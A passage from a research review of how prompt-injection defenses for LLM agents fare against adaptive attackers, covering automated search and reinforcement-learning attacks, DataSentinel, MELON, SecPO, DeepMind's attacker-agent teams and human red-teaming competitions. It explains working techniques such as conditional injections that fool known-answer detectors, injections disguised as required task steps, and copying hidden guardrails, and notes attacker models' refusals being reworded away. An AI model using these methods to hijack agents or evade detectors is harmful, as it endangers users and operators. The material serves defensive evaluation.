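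With 100 cases, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with most of these differences. The experiment's other limits matter more. An attacker rarely has the parameters of a commercial assistant, and the agents used small models. Zhan and colleagues also tested one defense at a time, and they optimized their strings only to trigger the agent's first action. The strings helped much less when stealing data required a second action.

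### Twelve defenses and a common attack loop

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a broader test, which later appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They attacked twelve defenses, two of which mainly target jailbreaks. All of their attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the most promising and updates the way it proposes new ones. The automated attacks carry out these steps in three ways:

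- The gradient attack is GCG. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for text and used this one against a single defense.
- The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write injections. The model submits a text, sees the response and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training then makes the approaches from the higher-scoring sessions more likely.
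- The search attack trains nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes new ones. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a pool of strong but varied texts. The attack may use up to 800 queries per scenario.

This loop automates some of what Tramèr and colleagues had said could not be automated. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the language model was given the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defense to read. People still chose the attack for each defense and wrote the scoring rules, which could fail. Against StruQ, a defense that trains the model to ignore instructions in data, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

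They ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with several base models. Each cell below gives the ASR of a standard fixed injection, then the ASR of the search attack. The last column shows MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
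| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Nasr and colleagues quote a static attack success rate (ASR) of 1% for these two defenses, but that figure comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model whose ASR was only 5% with no added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR by just two percentage points. The 1% static ASR is therefore mostly due to the model rather than to Spotlighting.

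Successful injections against Prompt Sandwiching often presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. The defense repeats the user's request, which makes the agent focus more on that task but gives no protection against an injection presented as part of it.

In its developers' tests, MetaSecAlign had an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case tested, though it only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is easier than making an agent call a tool with the right details. Many of the texts that succeeded against these trained models imitated messages from the system's operator. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense that also trains the model on attacks, failed every time. The other jailbreak defense, RPO, is an optimized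 protective prompt. It failed 98% of the time against the reinforcement learning attack and 96% of the time against the gradient attack.

In the tests of detectors, the attacker saw each detector's verdict and confidence score, which is more than most outsiders would get. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model, the ASR reached at least 90% against three detectors and 71% against PIGuard. Many successful attacks read like ordinary office notes, so a detector that blocked them would also block harmless mail. PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other three, but the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

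The remaining two defenses, MELON and DataSentinel, rely on secret checks. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and compares its actions across the two runs. The search attack also beat MELON in most scenarios. DataSentinel's developers had designed it with adaptive attackers in mind.

### Why minimax training did not secure DataSentinel

DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, which checks an email before the assistant reads it. The system gives a separate detection model an instruction to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the email. If the model's answer doesn't contain the key, the system blocks the email.

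Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved this check by making the detection model easier to hijack. A gullible model is more likely to follow an injection, and so to forget the key. They trained it by writing the contest with the attacker as a minimax problem, which in slightly simplified form is:

minimize over g: the average of max over x of [−K(g, x) − α × T(x)] + β × the average of K(g, clean text).

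Here g is the detection model and x is a text that contains an injection. K measures how far the detection model's answer is from the secret key, and T measures how far the assistant's answer is from what the attacker wants. The weights α and β balance the goals. The attacker picks x to make both K and T small, so that the text passes the check and still hijacks the assistant. The defender adjusts g to make K large for these texts but small for clean ones.

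DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, and the detector missed at most 6% of them, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text. It then missed 87%. They explain that the attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction in that case, because misleading data is enough.

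Nasr and colleagues used their reinforcement learning attack to make the assistant classify spam when the user had asked for sentiment, and the reverse. The hijacked assistant performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense, so the detector had stopped helping. This accuracy isn't an ASR, since someone who guesses between two labels is also often right. The attacker scored poorly at first, but midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

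The defense failed partly because Liu and colleagues could only approximate the attacker's half of the problem. Finding the best x for every pair of tasks would have taken too much computation, so their simulated attacker optimized a single string and placed it before every injected instruction. They acknowledged that this might make the attacker weaker. The attacker used GCG for ten steps in each of three training rounds, and the training tasks all came from one collection of texts to summarize. The resulting string was gibberish, whereas the text that later beat the detector redefined the task in plain sentences. Minimax training protects against the attacks that the inner search can find, and this search found nothing similar to that text.

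Better optimization might not have been enough, because the detection rule itself has a flaw. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the injected text and the instruction to repeat the key sit in the same prompt. An attacker can therefore write an injection that tells the model to repeat the key if the prompt asks for one, and otherwise to do what the attacker wants. The detection model repeats the key and passes the email as clean. The assistant's prompt has no instruction to repeat a key, so the assistant carries out the attack.

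DataSentinel's training makes this attack easier because a model that is more likely to follow injections also follows conditional ones more reliably. Choudhary and colleagues used the attack to reduce the detection rate to as little as 1.5% and get the assistant to perform the attacker's task up to 88% of the time, without optimization or access to the model's parameters.

Liu and colleagues had already tried a different form of the conditional instruction that later broke their defense. It was one of their three adaptive attacks, and their detector caught nearly all of them. Their training looked for the best detection model but kept the rule for using it fixed. If an attacker can exploit that rule whenever the detection model follows injections well, even an exact solution to their minimax training problem could have a high best-response ASR.

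### What a successful attack proves

One working attack refutes a claim that a defense stops attackers with a given level of access, but a failed attack proves much less, because another attacker may have a better idea. Nasr and colleagues' standard for an evaluation is that the evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defense and fail. By that standard, the original tests of these twelve defenses were too weak, and running more of the same fixed attacks would not have corrected them.

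Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defense and mostly kept the benchmark from its original evaluation, so the results come from different tasks and measures of success. They warn that the results are not necessarily comparable. The study was not designed to rank the defenses, and attack success rates of 100% for StruQ and 96% for MetaSecAlign do not show which is safer.

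The AgentDojo table is more uniform but still has to be read with care. Spotlighting appears to help GPT-5 Mini, with the ASR falling from 75% to 47%. Even with only 80 scenarios, a gap that large is unlikely to be sampling error. But Spotlighting may have made working texts harder to find with this search without reducing how many exist. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several parallel searches per scenario would also produce a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini. They didn't run that experiment, so 47% is a lower bound, and how much higher the ASR could go is unknown.

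Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because injections could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios, however they were worded. Their results are strong evidence against relying on protective prompts, training on known attacks, detectors or secret checks alone, but they provide little evidence about restrictions on what the agent can do.

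### When the attack is the weak part of the test

Automated attacks often fail too, especially against newer models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) on 80 AgentDojo scenarios without added defenses. In TAP, one language model writes several versions of an injection, another rates the agent's response to each, and only the best versions are developed further. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP reached an ASR of 45% and GCG reached 24%, although GCG used the model's parameters and TAP used only its outputs.

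Gradients seem to have contributed little even to that 24%. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided token swaps with random ones in two of the four environments, the attack success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG. GCG was also slower than TAP, taking about 1.5 hours per optimization run compared with 0.6.

The strings optimized for Qwen3-4B were then tested on seven other models. They succeeded in 22% to 36% of cases on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so an unselected set would probably have succeeded less often.

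This shows that gibberish strings transfer poorly from one family of models to another. Hofer and colleagues optimized strings only on models with 4 billion parameters, so they didn't measure how GCG would perform if run directly on GPT-5. This limitation hardly matters for outsiders, who can't get GPT-5's gradients. But the provider can, and it shouldn't assume from these results that gradient attacks would fail when it tests its own model.

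In tests by Hofer and colleagues, TAP succeeded in under 5% of attempts against GPT-5 without a defense. Nasr and colleagues got 75% against GPT-5 Mini, also without a defense. GPT-5 Mini is a smaller model, and their search could make 800 queries, while the TAP search could try little more than 100 texts in a run. Hofer and colleagues also ran each finished injection six times and averaged the results, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues needed only one success in a scenario. When Hofer and colleagues instead counted a scenario as a success if any of four independent runs produced one, the best TAP version succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of scenarios.

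Which injections work also depends on the model. Texts that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed against GPT-5. The successful injections against GPT-5 looked like normal content, such as payment details on a bill, or like a required step in the user's task. A benchmark of fixed attacks that relies on ordering the agent to drop its task will therefore make a newer model look safer than it is.

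The ASR also depends on the attacking model's ability. Hofer and colleagues used TAP to search for a single wording that would work across many tasks. The ASR against Qwen3-4B was 11% with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and 45% with GPT-5. An ASR from an automated test can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model comes out, even if the defended system stays the same.

Some attacking models also refused to write injections. In early runs with GPT-5-mini, 37% of the final injections in failed searches were empty for this reason. In a few cases, the model wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Changing the instructions cut the share of empty injections to 2%. An evaluator who hadn't read the attack texts could have mistaken these refusals for a strong defense.

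Later tests of MetaSecAlign show how widely results can vary for one defense. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to write injections, with a budget of 260 queries per scenario. Another model judged whether each new injection looked more promising than the best one so far, which provided useful feedback even while every attempt was failing. They reached an ASR of 22% on the 70B version, where fixed attack templates failed outright, but this was far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues found.

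Part of the difference may come from how much the attacker can see. Chen and colleagues note that the search attack assumes the attacker can read the agent's full output, while in their own attack the attacker needs to know only whether the injected action took place. They also had to write their own version of the search for comparison, because Nasr and colleagues hadn't released the code. The missing code also makes it harder for anyone else to confirm the 96%.

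*PISmith* (2026), which covers 13 benchmarks, found a similar spread for the smaller 8B version of MetaSecAlign. With one attempt, TAP had an average ASR of 11%, and two other search methods had 16% and 21%. RL-Hammer, an earlier reinforcement learning attack, reached 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten, and the paper's own method did better still. A developer who had tested only with TAP could have truthfully reported an ASR of 11% against an automated, adaptive attack.

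Adaptive tests also still cover some types of agent better than others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes existing adaptive tests for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. In the paper's own tests, the attacker knows how each defense works, including its prompts and decision rules, and refines the attack separately for each one. But the attacker gets at most ten rounds of queries and can't use what it learns on one page to attack another, so a defense that survives could still fail against a longer search.

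## Experiments that varied what the attacker knows and can spend

The attackers in these tests differed in several ways at once. Some saw more of the system than others, some had more attempts, and some used better models to write their injections. A few experiments kept the defense fixed and changed one of these factors at a time, which makes it easier to see how much each matters.

### Knowing the defense

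MELON, one of the secret checks that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent twice and works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. In that run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarize the tool results. A summary shouldn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tool results, and MELON flags an injection.

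Nasr and colleagues tested MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B with two versions of their search attack. They gave one version no information about the defense and used the other to simulate an attacker who knew MELON's paper and code perfectly.

| Attack on Llama 3.3 70B | ASR without a defense | ASR with MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed injection | 35% | 23% |
| Search, MELON unknown to the attacker | 100% | 76% |
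| Search, MELON known to the attacker | n/a | 95% |

MELON lowered the search attack's success rate by 24 percentage points when the attacker didn't know its design, but by only 5 when the attacker did, so most of the protection came from secrecy. The informed attacker quickly found a conditional injection that gives the agent different instructions if it is summarizing, similar to the injection that beat DataSentinel. In most scenarios, the uninformed attacker succeeded without this idea because it happened to find texts that triggered the malicious call only in the first run.

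This kind of secrecy is unlikely to last. MELON is a published method, so an operator could hide only that they use it. An attacker who merely suspects that MELON is in use can add the conditional wording as a precaution.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows a similar loss for a protective prompt, in a system where a language model narrates the results of a solver program. The prompt cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 61% to 14%. Two injection templates written to counter it succeeded 43% and 22% of the time, so less than half of the original reduction remained against the better one. Protective prompts tend to resemble one another, so an attacker could probably write such a template without seeing the prompt's exact wording.

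Knowing how a defense works is of little use to an attacker who can't use that knowledge to improve the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the defense Progent against a standard attack and one written by hand to target Progent. The handwritten attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack, though the paper cautions that the handwritten attack may have been weak.

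### Seeing the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a provider can choose whether to show it. In a November 2026 study at Google DeepMind, Kurakin and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from reading that reasoning. They report ARR@150, the share of scenarios in which none of the first 150 adaptive attempts succeeds, so higher is better for the defender. Gemini 3.8 Flash generated the attacks.

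| Defending model | ARR@150, reasoning hidden | ARR@150, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 92% |

In the study's 100 scenarios, eight attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded when its reasoning was visible, and none succeeded when it was hidden. That difference would be unusual if visibility had no effect. The 12-point gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash could still be partly luck, and the gaps for the two older models are too small to mean much.

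A provider can keep the reasoning hidden indefinitely by not returning it, so this secret should last longer than a secret design. But hiding the reasoning helped the models less than a stronger attacker hurt them. When the attacks came from Gemini 4 Argon instead, ARR@150 with hidden reasoning fell from 73% to 34% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 100% to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Attackers can also learn the rules of a hidden filter from its behavior. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) built copies of the filters around ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from outputs alone. The copies had a rule-matching rate above 92% and required less than $85 in query fees. An attacker with such a copy could test texts without the provider seeing the failures. The provider can block accounts that probe the filter, or change the filter so that existing copies go out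 of date, but an attacker can afford to make another copy at that price.

### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker who knows nothing about a defense's design can still learn from its responses. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defense for medical question-answering systems on 100 cases. Attacks designed around one of the defense's steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker who rewrote the text after each answer, up to five times, succeeded in 27% to 35%.

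This suggests that feedback helped attackers more than knowledge did, but the two groups of attacks weren't equally strong to begin with. Without the defense, the first group succeeded in 19% to 52% of cases and the second in 54% to 84%.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) compared attackers that had the same number of attempts but different information. Language models attacked other language models on three tasks, with up to 15 attempts in each contest. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's strength unless we also know what the attacker learns from each one.

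Jain and colleagues also varied whether the defender had access to earlier attempts. The attack success rate was 57% when each attempt began a new session and 31% when the defender had that history. It fell further, to 15%, when attackers received instructions tailored to a defender with memory. An email assistant that handles every message in a new session lacks this advantage.

Some tests change knowledge and feedback together. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "realistic" attacker, who has neither, from an "adaptive" one, who has both. Its defense reruns the agent with the outside data altered to have less influence on the agent's actions, and blocks any original tool call that the rerun doesn't repeat. Static attacks never succeeded against this defense. Attackers with full knowledge and feedback reached an ASR of 6.6% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0%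 against other defenses that had done well on static tests. These tests don't separate the effect of knowledge from that of feedback.

He and colleagues consider the fully informed attacker unlikely in the real world. That seems right if the attacker would have to watch a stranger's private session, but it is less convincing if anyone can sign up for the assistant and practice on it.

### From one attempt to fifteen

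The full benchmark, which Jain and colleagues also presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has 21 tasks in which the attacker controls part of the input, such as a vendor's answer to a security questionnaire or an author's reply to peer reviewers. Three models each played both attacker and defender, and every pairing competed five times on each task, for a total of 945 contests.

| Defending model | ASR after 1 round | ASR after 15 rounds |
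|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attack success was still rising when the attackers ran out of rounds. Jain and colleagues had revised the tasks during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which may make the contrast sharper than it would be on tasks chosen without that aim. Counting successes with a broader check that searches the whole output for forbidden information raises the total from 108 to 152.

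The choice of attacking model made about as much difference as the choice of defender. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 14% to 21% of its contests, depending on the defender, and GPT-5.4 in 3% to 7%. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each defender as the best attacker found alone, though they also had three times as many contests. A provider that tests with a single attacking model will probably miss weaknesses that another would find.

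The models also have different weaknesses, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up on selected tasks, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 3. On a task where the attacker falsely claims authority to have a paper accepted, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. An attacker who knows which model an assistant uses can therefore choose a goal that the model is bad at resisting.

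A successful attack can also take little effort to repeat. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs, which worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against the other two models.

### Google DeepMind's teams of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a much larger budget. In each of their 100 scenarios, the agent has tools from two unrelated areas. The user's task needs tools from one area, and the attacker wants the agent to make a specific call to a tool from the other. For example, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to log a particular blood pressure and heart rate.

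The attacker's text appears in the last tool result. An attempt succeeds only if the agent's next action calls the tool the attacker wants with almost exactly the right details. Calling that tool with the wrong details earns a partial score, so attackers can tell when they are getting close.

Sixteen AI agents work on each scenario in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 texts, for a total of 320. The agents share notes on a team whiteboard, read summaries of the other teams' notes, and can look up the best texts found so far. Each team also starts with a suggested strategy, usually from a collection that Kurakin and colleagues had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

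With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model and the defender's reasoning hidden, the resistance rates were:

| Defending model | ARR@150 | ARR at the full budget of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant, but its ASR rose from 13% at 150 attempts to 34% at 320. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an ARR of 87% at 150 attempts would imply an ARR of about 74% at 320 (0.87^(320/150)). The measured ARR was lower, at 66%, though with 100 scenarios the gap could be due to chance. Either way, the ASR showed no sign of levelling off by 320 attempts.

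The attacker's skill changed the results at least as much as the number of attempts did. These are the ARR@150 figures for three of the defenders:

| Attacking model | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31% | 34% | 87% |

An evaluator with only the three weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. When no attack succeeds in 100 scenarios, the usual 95% confidence interval allows for a true ASR of up to about 3 or 4%, but the stronger attacker reached 13%. The interval accounts for random variation in which scenarios were tested, not for the possibility that another attacker is more skilled.

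Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker's agents checked the shared results more often and so gathered around promising approaches sooner. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task required, and at avoiding suspicious wording. Among five attacking models, the strongest also had the highest score on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill at prompt injection and skill at exploiting software go together, but five models are too few to establish this.

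### Carrying lessons from one scenario to the next

In most of these runs, the collection of strategies stayed fixed, so the agents couldn't use what worked in one scenario to attack the next. Kurakin and colleagues also tried adding each successful approach to the collection as they went along. They measured ARR@150 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender:

| Attacking model | Prepared strategies, fixed | No strategies | Starts empty, adds each success |
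|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 91% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 35% | 5% |

The prepared strategies helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one, which could evidently find equally good strategies on its own. Learning during the test helped both, and it cut the defender's resistance to the stronger attacker from 35% to 5%. The budget was still 150 attempts per scenario, but attacks on later scenarios benefited from earlier attempts, so that number understates the effort behind them.

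A criminal who targets thousands of inboxes would naturally apply what they learned from one to the next. In the cost model, spreading the cost of a discovery over many targets also weakens deterrence. A benchmark that makes the attacker start afresh in every scenario can therefore overstate resistance to such a criminal. The result also depends on the number of scenarios, because a longer test gives the attacker more to learn from. Kurakin and colleagues made this comparison only against Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it is unknown how far Gemini 4 Argon's 87% would fall.

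### Harmless goals and missing outer defenses

Two choices in the DeepMind study limit how well its results apply to real products. The first was to give the attacker harmless goals. A model may refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger because the request is harmful, even if it would otherwise follow instructions in an email. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to measure only whether models ignore instructions in data, and harmless goals remove that other reason to refuse. They also argue that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. This is a reasonable case for the test, but the attack success rates probably overstate how often the same attackers could get a model to do something openly malicious.

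The second is that the researchers switched off the defenses that normally surround the Gemini models. They ran one test with these defenses on, in which GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. The attack succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries, whereas an existing public attack succeeded in 2.

That is much lower than the 99% recorded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in the main experiment. The test shows that the outer defenses don't stop every attack, but it can't show how much they contributed to the drop, because the goals, the attacker and the budget also changed.

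### What a successful attack costs

A defense can also make attacks more expensive without preventing them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, measured this for a new way of training models to resist injection. It builds on MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the response *w* that does the user's task over the response *l* that follows the injection. SecPO makes two changes. It trains on stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts by an automated search, and it uses a different loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

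loss = −log σ( β log [π(w | x′) / π₀(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x′) / π₀(l | x)] ).

Here x is the clean input and x′ is the same input with an injection. The trained model gives a response probability π, and the original model gives it π₀. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. MetaSecAlign's loss has x′ in all four places, so it compares the trained model with the original model's behavior under attack, when the original often favors *l*. SecPO's loss compares the trained model with the original's behavior on clean input, when the original strongly favors *w*, so the trained model has to prefer *w* by a wider margin to reach the same loss.

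Chen and colleagues rebuilt Nasr and colleagues' search attack and ran it on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts in each. The first three rows below show versions of the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The query counts and costs are averages over successful attacks only.

| Target | Median cost | Mean cost | Median queries | Mean queries | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | $0.43 | $0.88 | 13 | 26 | 81.3% |
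| MetaSecAlign | $2.56 | $5.92 | 53 | 109 | 78.8% |
| SecPO | $13.20 | $34.90 | 96 | 227 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.44 | $8.64 | 29 | 164 | 11.3% |

A successful attack cost an average of $34.90 and took an average of 227 queries against SecPO, compared with $5.92 and 109 queries against MetaSecAlign. The SecPO averages are rough because they come from only seven successes. The model completed 91% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about the same as without the defense.

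These averages leave out failed searches, so they greatly understate the attacker's difficulty. If every failed search used all 800 attempts, the attacker made about 325 queries per success against MetaSecAlign and about 8,600 against SecPO. That is a 26-fold increase, compared with a twofold increase when only successful searches are counted.

A sensible attacker would give up on difficult targets sooner. Four of the seven successes against SecPO came within 96 queries, so an attacker who stopped after 96 queries in every scenario would have needed at most 1,920 queries per success, still several times the figure for MetaSecAlign.

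The dollar figures depend on the price of the attacking model and will probably fall. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models. It costs less than $200 for all 80 scenarios even if every search fails, or $2.50 for up to 800 attempts at one target. They used the more expensive attacker for the results above, so the cheaper one may not be as strong.

Attackers may also be unable to use the most capable models. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct injections, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash helped. The DeepMind researchers, however, could run Gemini 4 Argon as an attacker without its safety classifiers. If refusals hold, providers can test their models against stronger attacker models than most outsiders can use, until a model that doesn't refuse becomes as capable.

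SecPO's developers ran these tests themselves, and earlier defenses also looked strong in their developers' adaptive tests. The search attack differed from the one used in training, which makes the result more convincing. But it was a general attack, and one designed specifically for SecPO may do better.

### What a single attack success rate hides

Converting the DeepMind results for Gemini 4 Argon from resistance to success gives four different attack success rates for the same model on the same scenarios:

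| Attacking model | Can read Argon's reasoning | ASR at 150 attempts | ASR at 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 0% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 8% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 13% | 34% |

Each attack success rate (ASR) applies to a particular number of attempts. The rate rises as the attacker makes more attempts, following a different curve for each combination of access and skill.

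Two defenses can have similar ASRs at one budget and very different ASRs at another. In the SecPO experiment, MetaSecAlign barely lowered the ASR at 800 attempts, from 81.3% for the undefended model to 78.8%. But the attack needed 53 queries to succeed in about 40% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign, compared with 13 against the undefended model. That difference is valuable if an operator can detect and block an attacker within 20 attempts, but it matters much less if attackers can practice on their own accounts.

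A curve that flattens doesn't prove that the remaining scenarios are safe. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, but they suspected that a search with more parallel attempts would make better use of a larger budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports long stretches without success followed by sudden breaks when direct injection was used to extract secrets from a chatbot. Five defenses had no full break in 25 rounds of ten attacks, but all five failed later, between rounds 39 and 277. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defenses, so they have an interest in the finding, but the pattern fits the other experiments.

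Kurakin and colleagues also didn't report a test of the combination that should favor the attacker most, in which Gemini 4 Argon attacks itself with its reasoning visible and lessons carried over between scenarios. The 34% is the highest ASR measured for that model in their study, but a better-informed attacker with the same 320 attempts would probably exceed it.

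## Human attackers, and defenses that providers keep retraining

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge they had to hijack an agent in one AgentDojo scenario. They typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so competitors kept shortening injections that already worked. The organizers hid the models' names and didn't say whether a defense was running.

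Somebody beat every challenge. The automated search had attacked 29 of the same combinations of scenario, model and defense, which allows a rough comparison:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 cases broken |
|---|---|
| All competitors together | 100% |
| Best competitor who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The two other competitors who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

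The best individual beat the search by about two cases, which could easily be luck. Most of the gap between 69% and 100% comes from counting hundreds of people as one attacker.

### Why a crowd does better than its members

If each of 20 people can break 20% of scenarios and their successes are independent, all 20 fail in a given scenario with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the crowd breaks about 99% of scenarios. If all 20 know only the same trick, the crowd breaks just 20%. A crowd's result therefore depends on how varied its members' ideas are as well as on their skill. The search was at a further disadvantage because it had only one run per case.

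The figure an operator needs depends on who is likely to attack. An email assistant with a million users faces a crowd of attackers, and once one of them publishes an injection that works, the others can use it. A company's internal tool may face a single resentful contractor, in which case the figures for individual attackers are more relevant.

The share of submissions that succeed is harder to interpret. In one Slack scenario, 28.8% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense and 43.7% beat it with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but the competition's rules could also explain the difference. Anyone who had found a working text could gain points by submitting shorter versions of it, and each one that worked raised the success rate.

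### The Gray Swan competitions

The company Gray Swan runs larger competitions in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design. But competitors saw only random names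 for the models, which limits possible bias.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. One attack, for example, had to make an assistant mark an urgent contract email as read and leave it out of its summary.

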